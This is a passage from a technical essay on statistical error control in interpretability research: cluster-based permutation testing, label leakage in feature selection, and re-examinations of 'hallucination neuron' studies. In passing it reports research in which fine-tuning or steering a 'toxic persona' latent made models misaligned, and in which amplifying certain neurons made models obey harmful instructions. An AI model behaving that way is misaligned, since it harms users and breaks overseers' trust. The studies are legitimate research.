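$$\alpha_R = \frac{\alpha}{K-d}.$$

Once it has rejected a cluster C, the level for each remaining member is

$$\frac{\alpha_R}{|C| - \max(1, d_C)},$$

where d_C is the number of members it has rejected so far. The procedure runs as a loop:

1. Reject every cluster whose p-value is at most α_R.
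2. In the rejected clusters, reject every member whose p-value is at most its level.
3. Update the members' levels, which rise with each rejection, and repeat step 2 until no more members pass.
4. Update α_R, which rises whenever a cluster has lost all its members, and return to step 1. Stop when a full round rejects nothing new.

These thresholds combine the inheritance procedure with Shaffer's improvement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this combination needs the assumption that the exclusive-or example violates. Unlike Meinshausen, they give every cluster the same significance level regardless of its size, because a short stretch of DNA may matter as much as a long one.

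FWER control follows from Goeman and Solari's two conditions. Monotonicity holds because the denominators only shrink. For the single-step condition, suppose the procedure has rejected all the false hypotheses and no true ones. A cluster whose hypothesis is true uses a level of α_R. If a cluster's hypothesis is false and t of its members' hypotheses are true, Shaffer's assumption means that at least one member's hypothesis is false, so the denominator is exactly t and the t members together use α_R. The d clusters with no true hypotheses left use nothing, so the total is (K − d)α_R = α.

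The clusters in this sum depend on the activations but not on the labels, so conditioning on the clustering fixes them. The bound therefore holds for each clustering the rule might produce, and so on average over all of them.

### Why the procedure does not need subset pivotality

The Westfall–Young correction, a well-known alternative, sets a single threshold from the most extreme result in each shuffle, here the smallest p-value among all the tests. But shuffling removes every association, so it simulates the complete null, in which no latent is related to the label. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* notes that methods based on the smallest p-value in general control the FWER only weakly, meaning only when every null hypothesis is true.

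A condition called subset pivotality is enough for strong control. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* defines it to mean that the p-values for any subset of the null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether we assume that the hypotheses in that subset are true or that all hypotheses are true. A study of correlations between latents can violate this condition. Suppose a researcher tests all three pairs among latents A, B and C. The p-values for A with B and A with C are almost equal if B and C are near copies, but unrelated if all three latents are independent. Their joint distribution thus depends on whether the null hypothesis for B with C is true.

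Kim and colleagues' procedure needs only weak control within each cluster, because it uses the smallest p-value only to test whether Y is independent of all the cluster's members jointly. When that hypothesis is true, shuffling reproduces the distribution of the smallest p-value. The procedure then adds up significance levels across clusters, which is valid however the p-values depend on each other.

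### What it found in tumours

Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to 145 breast cancer samples, of which 96 had oestrogen receptors and 49 did not. The data recorded whether each of 383 DNA regions was lost, normal or gained in each tumour. The clustering algorithm joined neighbouring regions with similar patterns, up to nine at a time, by maximising a likelihood summed over the samples. It did not use the receptor status. It produced 63 clusters, although the adjusted p-values in the paper's table are consistent with at least 67.

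They ran 20,000 permutations and compared the results with Holm's method on the regions alone. Holm's method is a refinement of Bonferroni that divides α by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected. At α = 0.05, the hierarchical procedure found 8 clusters and 15 regions, while Holm's method found 13 regions. Two of the 8 clusters contained no region that Holm's method found. At α = 0.1, both found the same 18 regions. In a smaller set of 37 colorectal tumours, the hierarchical procedure found one cluster at α = 0.05, and neither method found any region. The hierarchical procedure's advantage is therefore mostly in finding clusters, with little gain for single regions.

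The gain comes from correlation between regions. In one cluster of eight regions, the smallest regional p-value was 0.0002. Multiplying it by eight would give 0.0016, which is above the cluster threshold of about 0.0007. The shuffles accounted for the correlation and gave a cluster p-value of 0.0006, the same as correcting for three independent tests. The cluster passed, but none of its regions passed individually, because their threshold was about 0.0001.

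The p-values used in the comparison with Holm's method seem to leave the original ordering out of the count, the error Phipson and Smyth warn against. Some are zero even after correction for multiple testing, which is impossible with 20,000 shuffles if the original is counted. The table's values also imply that for four of Holm's 13 regions, exactly 2 of the 20,000 shuffles were as extreme as the original. Counting the original changes 2/20,000 to 3/20,001, which Holm's multiplier of 374 raises to an adjusted p-value of 0.056, so Holm's method should have found only 9 regions. In the one cluster for which the table lists several significant regions, all six stay significant under the hierarchical procedure, so the error probably understated that procedure's advantage over Holm's method.

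### An unrelated latent that resembles a related one

Under the complete null, where Y is independent of all the latents jointly, any selection rule that ignores the labels is safe, even one that is not order-invariant. The labels are still independent draws from one distribution after the researcher has seen every activation. Shuffling the labels therefore remains valid even if the researcher clusters the latents, plots them, drops some, or chooses twenty by eye.

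The guarantee is narrower when some latents are related to the behaviour, as interpretability researchers usually expect. The theorem covers the conditional null, which is that a latent is independent of Y given the clustering, but a latent can be independent of Y without satisfying that null.

Suppose 10,000 latents have roughly normal activity on 200 prompts. Latent 1, the most active, has a correlation of 0.6 with refusal. The other 9,999 are independent of refusal, of latent 1 and of each other. The researcher's rule clusters the most active latent with the latent that has the highest correlation with it, and puts the rest in a second cluster. This rule is label-blind and order-invariant.

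The best match for latent 1 among 9,999 unrelated latents typically has a sample correlation with it of about 0.27 by chance. Because latent 1 tracks refusal, the match has an expected correlation with refusal of 0.6 × 0.27, or 0.16, in this sample. With two clusters and α = 0.05, Kim and colleagues' procedure tests the match at 0.025 after rejecting the cluster's null hypothesis. Passing that test requires a correlation of about 0.16, so the match passes roughly half of the time. On fresh prompts, its correlation with refusal would average zero.

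Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the problem because it breaks the link between refusal and latent 1. The lookalike correlates with refusal under the original labels because it resembles latent 1, and shuffling removes that correlation, so the original ordering can't be treated as one more shuffle.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Conditional on the rule having chosen this latent for its resemblance to latent 1, the latent's activity is statistically dependent on refusal, so its conditional null is false and rejecting it is formally correct. But most readers would take "this latent is related to refusal" as a claim about the unconditional null, and for that claim the FWER in this example is about 50%.

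The example is deliberately unfavourable, because having only two clusters makes the threshold lenient. If the rule had paired up all 10,000 latents, the first threshold for each pair would be 0.00001, which the lookalike would pass well under 1% of the time. The cluster finding is correct in both cases, because the cluster does contain a latent related to refusal, but the claim about the individual lookalike is unreliable.

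Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, describe another case in which a step that does not use the labels loses error control. A researcher divides the samples into two groups with a clustering algorithm, keeps the genes that differ most between those groups, and tests them against the real labels. If some genes are strongly related to the labels, the two groups will largely match the labels, and the filter will keep the genes with the strongest test results.

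The same paper also identifies a safe kind of filter. If a researcher drops latents whose variance over all prompts is below a fixed cutoff, the decision about each latent depends only on that latent's own values. When those values are independent of Y, selecting on them cannot make them depend on Y, so the unconditional null still holds. In data on 12,625 genes from 79 leukaemia patients, filtering by variance before testing increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. A clustering rule is riskier because it compares latents with each other, so the decision about one latent can depend on others that may carry information about Y.

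If any latent is related to the behaviour, the conditional null is, strictly speaking, false for almost every unrelated latent. Even when a rule leaves a latent out of latent 1's cluster, we learn that the two were not very similar in this sample, which slightly limits how the latent can correlate with refusal. This effect is usually negligible, but because of it the theorem, read literally, covers very few latents. The theorem's practical value depends on how often unrelated latents are clustered with related ones.

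### How often do clusters form by coincidence?

Kim and colleagues checked this for their tumours. They shuffled the positions of the regions so that no two neighbours came from the same chromosome, which removed the real dependence between neighbours, and reran the clustering algorithm. Over 25 shuffles, the 383 regions formed 382.2 clusters on average, and never fewer than 381. The algorithm therefore made fewer than one coincidental join per shuffle on average, compared with about 320 joins in the real data. In the colorectal data, the 436 shuffled regions formed 434.5 clusters on average.

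This is good evidence that the clusters in the tumour data are real. If two regions are truly dependent and one is related to receptor status, the other usually is too, so its unconditional null is also false. Unrelated regions should rarely cluster with related ones by chance in these data.

The result may not hold for latents. The tumour algorithm could join only neighbours, so it had fewer than 400 possible pairs, whereas 10,000 latents form about 50 million. Even if the latents are independent and their activity is roughly normal, about 400 of these pairs will have a correlation of at least 0.3 over 200 prompts. A researcher can run the equivalent check by separately shuffling each latent's activity across the prompts, clustering again, and counting how many latents still join. If many do, the researcher should use a stricter rule or more text.

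A second safeguard is stability. Suppose the rule produces one particular clustering in all but a fraction δ of samples. Whenever it does, the procedure makes the same rejections as if that clustering had been fixed beforehand, so the FWER for the unconditional nulls is at most α + δ. Kim and colleagues measured stability by leaving out a tenth of the data at a time and comparing the resulting clusters with the original ones. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance, the average agreement was 0.969 for the breast cancer data and 0.963 for the colorectal data. These high scores do not give a value for δ, because a few regions may still change clusters in almost every sample, and leaving out a tenth of the data changes it much less than collecting a new sample would.

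They also repeatedly split the breast cancer samples into two parts and tested on the second, using clusters learned either from that same part (the one-dataset method) or from the first part (separate clustering). At α = 0.2, separate clustering confirmed 94.3% of the regions that the one-dataset method had rejected and 99.9% of those it had not. For membership of a significant cluster, the figures were 93.2% and 99.8%. The choice of samples for clustering therefore made little difference to the findings. However, the comparison can't measure the false positive rate, because both methods tested the same samples with the same labels, so any chance patterns in that data could affect both.

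### What a hypothesis about a random cluster means

The data determine the clusters and therefore which hypotheses the researcher tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fit the traditional setting, but they argue that the FWER is still well defined given the clusters. In their view, the procedure clearly separates the information used to form the clusters from the information used to test them. They also did not want to set aside samples just for clustering, because good tumour tissue is expensive and scarce, and some DNA changes occur in only 5% of patients.

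Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, argue more generally that hypotheses can be random, meaning that the data determine which ones are tested. Letting the data suggest the question is not circular, because the true distribution is fixed before the data are drawn. Scientists already test hypotheses suggested by earlier experiments, whose data were also random. Fithian and colleagues require a test's error rate to hold given that the hypothesis was selected for testing. For example, suppose researchers measure many quantities with standard normal noise and test only those whose estimates are more than 1 away from zero. The usual 5% test, with its cutoff of 1.96, then wrongly rejects about 16% of the true null hypotheses they test. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

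This defence supports only part of what Kim and colleagues do. In Fithian and colleagues' example, the null hypothesis is that the true effect is zero, both before and after selection, and only the error rate is conditional. Kim and colleagues put the condition into the null hypothesis, so a latent's hypothesis can change from true to false because of the cluster it is assigned to. The test of the lookalike latent fails by Fithian and colleagues' standard because the procedure rejects its unconditional null half the time, even though that null is true.

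Meeting that standard would require knowing the distribution of the test statistic given that the rule formed this cluster. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) notes that the complexity of many selection algorithms has held back the conditional approach. Kim and colleagues' shuffles are easy to use with almost any clustering algorithm because they don't require calculating this distribution, but they test only the weaker null hypothesis.

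Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) argue in *Inference conditional on selection* that it is worth asking for an error rate that holds given the selection, even though an average over all possible selections is easier to guarantee. They simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true mean of 4 and the others had means of 0, and computed Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence intervals for the winner. The intervals contained the winner's true mean 98.3% of the time overall but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won, so a researcher who picks the wrong winner is also more likely to misjudge its mean. The bound of α + δ has the same weakness, because the extra errors can all occur in samples with unusual clusters. Neufeld and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether to require a conditional guarantee, and that such a guarantee sometimes leaves almost no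 power.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue instead that selecting and conditioning are never necessary for power. They treat selecting and testing as a single method applied to every hypothesis that the selection could have produced. If this method controls its error rate given each possible selection, it also controls the rate on average, so some method that tests the full set of hypotheses directly always rejects at least as much. They call this result "completely trivial" as mathematics. In the breast cancer data, clusters are runs of at most nine neighbouring regions, so there are fewer than 3,500 possible clusters and a researcher could test them all. When latents can combine freely, the number of possible clusters is enormous, and the result doesn't provide a practical method.

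A regression avoids the conditional null. Renaux, Buzdugan and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies*, cluster genetic variants by their correlations and then test whether the variants in a cluster have nonzero coefficients in a model of the trait that includes all the variants. Such a model describes Y given all of X, so conditioning on a clustering computed from X changes neither the model nor the null hypothesis. In the earlier example, the lookalike's coefficient is zero whether or not the lookalike resembles latent 1 in the sample, because the model already accounts for latent 1.

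However, this answers a different question and requires much stronger assumptions. The model must be correct, and when there are more variants than people, only a few variants can have an effect. Renaux and colleagues' method of repeatedly splitting the sample also requires the nonzero coefficients to be large enough to detect, an assumption they call unrealistic in many applications. Simple label shuffling can't test these coefficients because it also breaks the relation between Y and latent 1.

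For most interpretability studies, it is simpler to fix the clusters beforehand. Kim and colleagues noted that this may be attractive when researchers have extra measurements of X without labels. Such extra data are rare for tumours but common for language models, since anyone can run a model on more text and record its latents. A researcher can cluster the latents on a large body of unlabelled text and then use all 200 labelled prompts to test those clusters. If the text is independent of the prompts, the null hypotheses are the same whether or not one conditions on the clusters. The text need not resemble the prompts for the tests to be valid, although poorly matched clusters would reduce power. The hypotheses are also about named sets of latents, so another researcher can test them on new prompts without repeating the clustering.

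## Which steps of an interpretability study use the behaviour labels

Clustering is only one of the steps between raw activations and a reported finding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues describe a way to find what in a text predicts an outcome, such as what makes people click on a headline. They train an SAE on the texts without using the outcome data, use that data to select the latents that predict the outcome, and have a language model describe each selected latent in words.

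A step is label-blind if shuffling the behaviour labels beforehand would not change its result, and label-using otherwise. This applies to judgements as well as computations. A researcher who reads twenty refusals and decides that a latent "looks like refusal" has used the labels just as much as a program that computes a correlation.

| Step | Uses the labels? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training an SAE on unlabelled text | No | Training minimises the error in rewriting the activations, and Y plays no part in that error |
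| Dropping latents that are rarely active | No | The count of prompts on which a latent is active stays the same under any labels |
| Filtering by mean activation or variance over all prompts | No | Shuffling the labels changes neither quantity |
| Clustering by decoder direction (the direction a latent adds when the SAE rewrites an activation) | No | The directions belong to the trained SAE |
| Clustering by co-activation | No | Which latents are active together doesn't depend on which prompts the model refused |
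| Ranking by difference in class means or by correlation with Y | Yes | Y is in the formula |
| Fitting a probe (a simple classifier) with an L1 penalty | Yes | The probe keeps the features that best predict Y |
| Attribution to the behaviour's output | Yes | The formula contains a measure of the behaviour |
| Picking the layer where a probe is most accurate | Yes | Accuracy compares predictions with Y |
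| Picking the latents that changed most in fine-tuning | Yes, if the fine-tuning produced the behaviour | "Before" and "after" then stand in for Y |
| Naming a latent after reading labelled examples | Yes | The reader would have chosen another name if the labels had been different |

If the SAE was trained on text other than the tested prompts, clusters based on its decoder directions are fixed in advance. If the clusters are based on co-activation in the tested prompts, the permutation proof covers only the conditional null.

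Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula for one of them, edge attribution patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and on an altered version that does not, then scores the connection from component u to component v as

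$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}.$$

Here x_u and x′_u are the activations of u on the original and altered prompts. 𝓛 measures the behaviour, for example as the log-probability of a refusal, and the last factor is the rate at which 𝓛 changes with the activations of v. 𝓛 contains the same information as the behaviour labels, even if the researcher never loads a column of them, and the two prompts in each pair differ in the behaviour by design.

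Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy can inflate that accuracy, even when there are few layers. Suppose a model has 26 layers, none of which carries any information about Y, and a researcher measures a probe's accuracy at each layer on 200 held-out prompts. Each accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so if the layers were independent, the highest would typically reach 57%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. The researcher needs new prompts to measure the accuracy at the chosen layer.

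Fine-tuning comparisons use the labels less obviously. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations too, and then ranked SAE latents by how much their mean activation had risen. If Y indicates whether an activation came from the model before or after fine-tuning, this ranks the latents by difference in class means. The rise in the top latents would therefore be poor evidence if it were measured on the texts used for the ranking.

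Instead, the researchers tested latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations and seeing what the model writes. Steering the original model with a latent they named "toxic persona" made it misaligned. The ranking didn't use the steered responses, so luck in the ranking can't explain the misalignment. But reporting only the best of many steered latents would overstate that latent's effect.

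*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search in four models, where only 7–27% of latents changed at all. The researchers sorted latents into categories such as jailbreaks and sarcasm and used the categories to choose about 30 latents per model for steering, so the selection also depended on judgements about what the latents meant.

### Filtering latents before testing them

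Each latent a researcher drops before testing makes the correction for the others more lenient. Bourgon and colleagues call this independent filtering when the filter statistic is independent of the test statistic under the null hypothesis but correlated with it otherwise. The independence keeps the p-values valid, and the correlation increases power because the filter tends to keep latents related to the label.

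The researcher tests only the latents that pass the filter, so only those can become false positives. The validity of the tests therefore depends on how these latents' test statistics are distributed given that they passed. If passing the filter is independent of an unrelated latent's test statistic, that statistic has the same distribution as it would without the filter. The researcher can then use the ordinary p-values and divide α by the number of remaining latents.

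For independent, normally distributed data, Bourgon and colleagues show that the overall mean and the overall variance are both independent of the two-group t-statistic under the null. If the data are only exchangeable, any filter that ignores the order of the observations is independent of the Wilcoxon statistic, which compares the two groups by rank. Such a filter also leaves the values of a latent unrelated to the labels exchangeable, so a researcher can filter first and shuffle the labels afterwards.

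Suppose a study tests 10,000 latents on 200 prompts, half of them refusals. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 0.000005. If a latent is active on only three prompts, the strongest possible association is for all three to have the same label, which happens in about 25% of label shuffles. A permutation test can reject a latent's null hypothesis only if the latent is active on at least 18 prompts, so dropping latents active on fewer loses no discoveries. If 2,000 remain, the threshold rises to 0.000025, and a latent with roughly normal activity needs a correlation of about 0.29 instead of 0.32.

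Genetics researchers filter for the same reason. *RNA-Seq workflow* recommends excluding genes with low average counts, because sampling noise hides any real difference in them. But a poorly chosen filter can reduce the number of discoveries. Bourgon and colleagues found that, in their leukaemia data, removing more than a quarter of the genes by overall mean gave substantially fewer discoveries than no filter. Filtering by variance did not have this effect. Removing half of the genes at random roughly halved the discoveries.

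*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first ranked latents by how often they were active. This favoured latents that were almost always active, and every "most interpretable" latent it produced responded most strongly to the word "the". Choosing the most selective latents instead produced ones whose top words occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. The paper finally required a word to occur at least 60 times before scoring its latent.

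Some filters that sound reasonable invalidate the test. One example, discussed by Bourgon and colleagues, keeps a gene if its average is high in at least one of the two groups. An unrelated latent can pass such a filter because its average over the refusals is high by chance, which also makes the two groups look different. If the filter requires one group's average to be at least two standard errors above the latent's true mean, an ordinary 5% test rejects the null hypothesis for about 35% of the unrelated latents that pass.

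van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, describe the condition in terms of p-values. The correction is biased unless the filter removes unrelated genes with equal probability across the whole range of p-values. A filter on the higher group average fails because it mostly removes unrelated genes with large p-values and leaves too many with small ones. A researcher can also spoil a good filter by trying several cutoffs and keeping the one that gives the most discoveries, since the number of discoveries depends on the labels.

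### Random batches, balanced prompts and dropped prompts

Some researchers train an SAE on the same activations that they later test. The permutation result still holds in this case if the computer draws the batch order at random. The result requires a rule that ignores the order of the prompts, and a different batch order gives slightly different latents. But randomly shuffling a reordered file gives the same distribution of batches as randomly shuffling the original, so the trained SAE has the same distribution for every file order, which is enough for the proof.

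The random draw is essential because if the file lists all refusals first and training follows that order, a prompt's position reveals its label. A researcher who trains with several random seeds and keeps the SAE with the strongest refusal latent has also used the labels. Even with a random order and a single seed, the latents depend on the tested prompts and may fit peculiarities of those prompts, so a result about the latents may not hold for new prompts. Training the SAE on other text is safer.

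Balancing prompts by label uses the labels to choose prompts, not latents. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests and the researcher collects 100 refusals and 100 compliances. If a latent is independent of refusal, it has the same distribution in both groups, so the null hypothesis stays true and all orderings of the 200 labels are equally likely. The test is therefore valid, but balancing changes the size of the correlation. If the latent has the same variance in both groups, a correlation of 0.30 in the balanced set corresponds to 0.14 among ordinary requests.

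Dropping prompts after inspecting them can create a correlation between a latent and a behaviour that are unrelated. Suppose a latent is active on half of 200 prompts and the model refuses half, independently, so that each of the four combinations has 50 prompts. The researcher reads the 50 prompts on which the latent was active but the model complied, and drops 25 of them as ambiguous. In the remaining 175 prompts, the latent has a correlation of 0.17 with refusal (p-value about 0.03). Shuffling the remaining labels can't correct for this, because the researcher would have dropped different prompts if the labels had been different. If someone who could not see the activations had applied the same standard to all 200 prompts, the correlation would have stayed near zero.

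Dropping prompts based only on their labels is valid, but it can exaggerate the association between a feature and the label. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for latents that separate entities a model knows from those it does not. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. A latent will probably separate these two groups more clearly than it would if the discarded entities were included. The paper also split the entities into training, validation and test sets of 50%, 10% and 40%, which makes it possible to select latents on one set and measure them on another.

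### How the H-Neurons study selected and tested its neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in 1,000 of a language model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate, meaning give a plausible but false answer. For each of six models, they sampled ten answers to each question from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without admitting ignorance.

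For each neuron, they computed the size of its output relative to the total output of its layer. They averaged this separately over the tokens (pieces of words) that state the answer and over the remaining tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, choosing the weights θ to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

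The second term is the L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. To choose λ, Gao and colleagues maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. The selection therefore used the labels twice, and it also used the results of an intervention.

The finished classifiers were tested on new responses, with one sampled answer per question. For Mistral-7B, accuracy was 78.4% on TriviaQA and 75.5% on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, compared with 61.7% and 59.4% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. The finished classifiers beat the random-neuron classifiers for all six models on TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of web questions called NQ-Open. On questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine, they did so for every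 model except Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

This is good evidence that the neurons predict hallucination as a group. The methods section doesn't specify whether the TriviaQA test questions were separate from those used to choose λ, but the other three datasets were not used in the selection. Each model had only one H-Neuron classifier, so there was no search through test results to correct for.

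Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The increase was not steady in every model. They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply.

None of these tests shows that these particular neurons are special. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity. The classifier's predictions then depend only on θ₁ + θ₂, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) predict equally well and have the same L1 penalty. If the neurons are near copies instead of exact ones, chance variation in the sample determines which one gets the weight and which gets zero. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 for the first two choices and ½ for the third, so it spreads the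 weight over both neurons. A comparison with random neurons can't detect the problem, because random neurons are rarely near copies of the selected ones.

### What the re-examination found

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked for this in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They started with 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and again kept only those that the model always or never answered correctly. They used a fixed penalty and counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty and counted only positive weights. On TriviaQA, they selected 9 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, while the proportion in the original study would give about 35.

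Hallucination detection replicated. On held-out questions, Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so guessing would give 0.5.

The choice of neurons was much less stable.

| Check on Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (in size) with an unselected neuron | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
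| Average overlap of selections from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 selection also among the top neurons under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one close substitute that the probe had left out. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even with only 100 responses, the best match among 348,160 unrelated neurons with roughly normal activity would have a correlation of about 0.44.

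The overlap in the second row is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons. A slightly different sample would therefore have changed more than a third of the "hallucination neurons".

Transferring probes between datasets gives the clearest sign that different neurons carry the same information. The probes for NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, far more than expected from two random draws from the whole network. Cavus and colleagues suggest that these shared neurons point to a partly shared mechanism, but say they may only represent larger groups of correlated neurons.

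Cavus and colleagues also consider the neurons' causal effect confirmed, but their evidence is weaker. When they suppressed the TriviaQA neurons in Gemma, the share of correct answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to how the neurons were selected. Their significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unaltered, not with suppressing random neurons. For MedGemma on BioASQ, the p-value was 0.026, just above the 0.025 threshold under a Bonferroni correction for two tests.

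If the neurons produced hallucinations, suppressing them should have made answers more accurate, but accuracy fell in both models. This may be partly because the suppressed set included neurons with negative weights, which predict correct answers. Cavus and colleagues propose a better control, suppressing the close substitutes that the probe left out, but they did not run it.

It seems right to judge detection and localisation separately. The H-Neurons study separated selection from testing well enough to support its claim about detection. For localisation, the evidence supports only a claim about groups of correlated neurons, because held-out data can't show which of several nearly identical neurons is responsible.

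In April, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) had already questioned how broadly the finding holds, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. They trained L1 probes on 1,000 questions in each of six domains, using five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on held-out questions from the same domain but 0.563 on other domains, and they concluded that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But the domains also differ in the kind of task, so the drop may not be due to subject matter. For example, misjudging the sentiment of a financial sentence or overlooking a flaw in code is an error, but it isn't really fabricating a fact.

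Vaddi and Vaddi refitted each probe with five random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467 between the selections. About a third of the selection therefore changes with the seed, although they take the overlap as confirmation that the neurons reflect "genuine signal". They tested each of their 60 probes with 20 permutations, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/21, or 0.048. No probe could therefore pass a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests, which needs at least 1,199 permutations. Their main comparison, of performance within and across domains, used 10,000 permutations and doesn't have this problem.

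### Studies that separate selection from testing, and studies that do not

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to decide which latents counted as active, run the tests and choose candidates. They used a separate 1,755 prompts for every gradient, intervention and estimate. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each of eleven tasks, so the FDR guarantee applies to each task and not to all eleven together.

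They also disclose with unusual care how they chose their opening example, a striking case about the languages of Turkey. They state that they wrote the selection rule after the main analysis and that only this case satisfied it. Readers can therefore treat the example as an illustration and rely on the aggregate results for evidence.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the SAEs, 20% to score the latents and 20% for the final test. Training the SAEs on separate text also prevents them from fitting peculiarities of the test text, but the three-way split leaves only 240 sequences for each of the later stages. The researchers excluded some latents because they were too rare in the test sequences to judge.

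Researchers do not always need to split the data. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) shows economists how to search texts for differences between groups, such as the treated and untreated people in a randomised trial. The researcher runs every text through a language model with an existing SAE, records whether each latent was active anywhere in the text, and tests all the latents on the full dataset. Because the researcher does not select latents before testing, a correction for the total number of latents covers the whole search.

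Carlson's procedure controls the probability of at least k false rejections, called the k-FWER, which is the ordinary FWER when k is 1. It allows any dependence between the latents, but the guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the number of texts grows. A researcher could still try several SAEs and publish the one with the best results, so Carlson suggests registering the choice in advance.

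*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE latents with neurons as units for studying how a model stores facts. The researchers selected latents and tested them on the same data. For each fact, they selected the latents whose activation exceeded a fixed fraction of the maximum, set them to zero, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. With latents from one part of the network, the probability fell by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as with neurons. They compared the methods with paired t-tests and described no correction for multiple comparisons.

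Chen and colleagues selected latents by their activations, not by the drop in probability. As long as they did not tune the threshold on the results, a latent could not have been selected for happening to have a large effect when removed, so reusing the data is less serious here than it sounds. They also asked a language model to predict the activations of the selected latents, and scored each latent by how well the predictions matched. That test uses the activations as its label, so the same threshold is no longer label-blind and could bias the scores. Whether a step is label-blind therefore depends on which variable the later test uses as its label.

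| Study | What selected the features | What tested them | Separate data? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | L1 probe on TriviaQA | Accuracy on four datasets | Yes for three, unspecified for TriviaQA | None needed for the single classifier per model |
| Cavus and colleagues | L1 probe on each dataset | AUROC and suppression on held-out questions | Yes | None described |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | L1 probe in each domain | AUROC within and across domains | Yes | None described for the 60 separate tests |
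| Guo and colleagues | Importance tests on 7,063 prompts | Gradients and interventions on 1,755 prompts | Yes | Benjamini–Hochberg within each task |
| Carlson | Nothing, since every latent is tested | Tests on the full dataset | No, and not needed | k-FWER |
| Chen and colleagues | Activation threshold | Effect of setting the features to zero | No | None described |

These are examples and not a random sample, so they don't indicate how common each practice is.

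### Naming a latent and testing the name

Researchers usually finish by naming a latent. If a researcher reads the 20 texts on which a latent is most active, names it "refusal", and then reports that 18 of the 20 involve refusal, they have used the same texts to choose the name and to test it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) avoids this. It requires a latent to be active on at least 80 sequences, uses 20 of them to write the explanation, and excludes those 20 from the evaluation.

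Separate texts are still not enough if the way the test is built reveals the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem on Neuronpedia, a website that stores latents and their explanations. In one of Neuronpedia's tests, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. Passages on which the latent was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the inactive passages had, reached 96.9% accuracy, while the language models that read the explanation reached 83.8%.

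Chen also devised a rule that did not need that number, fixed it, and then registered a test on 500 new latents. The rule scored 90.2%, against 84.4% for the language models. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a name is right, although Chen did not find that the flaw changes how latents rank against each other. When Chen cut passages at random positions and had a model predict activations from the explanation, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations. The correlation fell to 0.01 when explanations were swapped between latents, so the explanations do contain information about what activates a latent.

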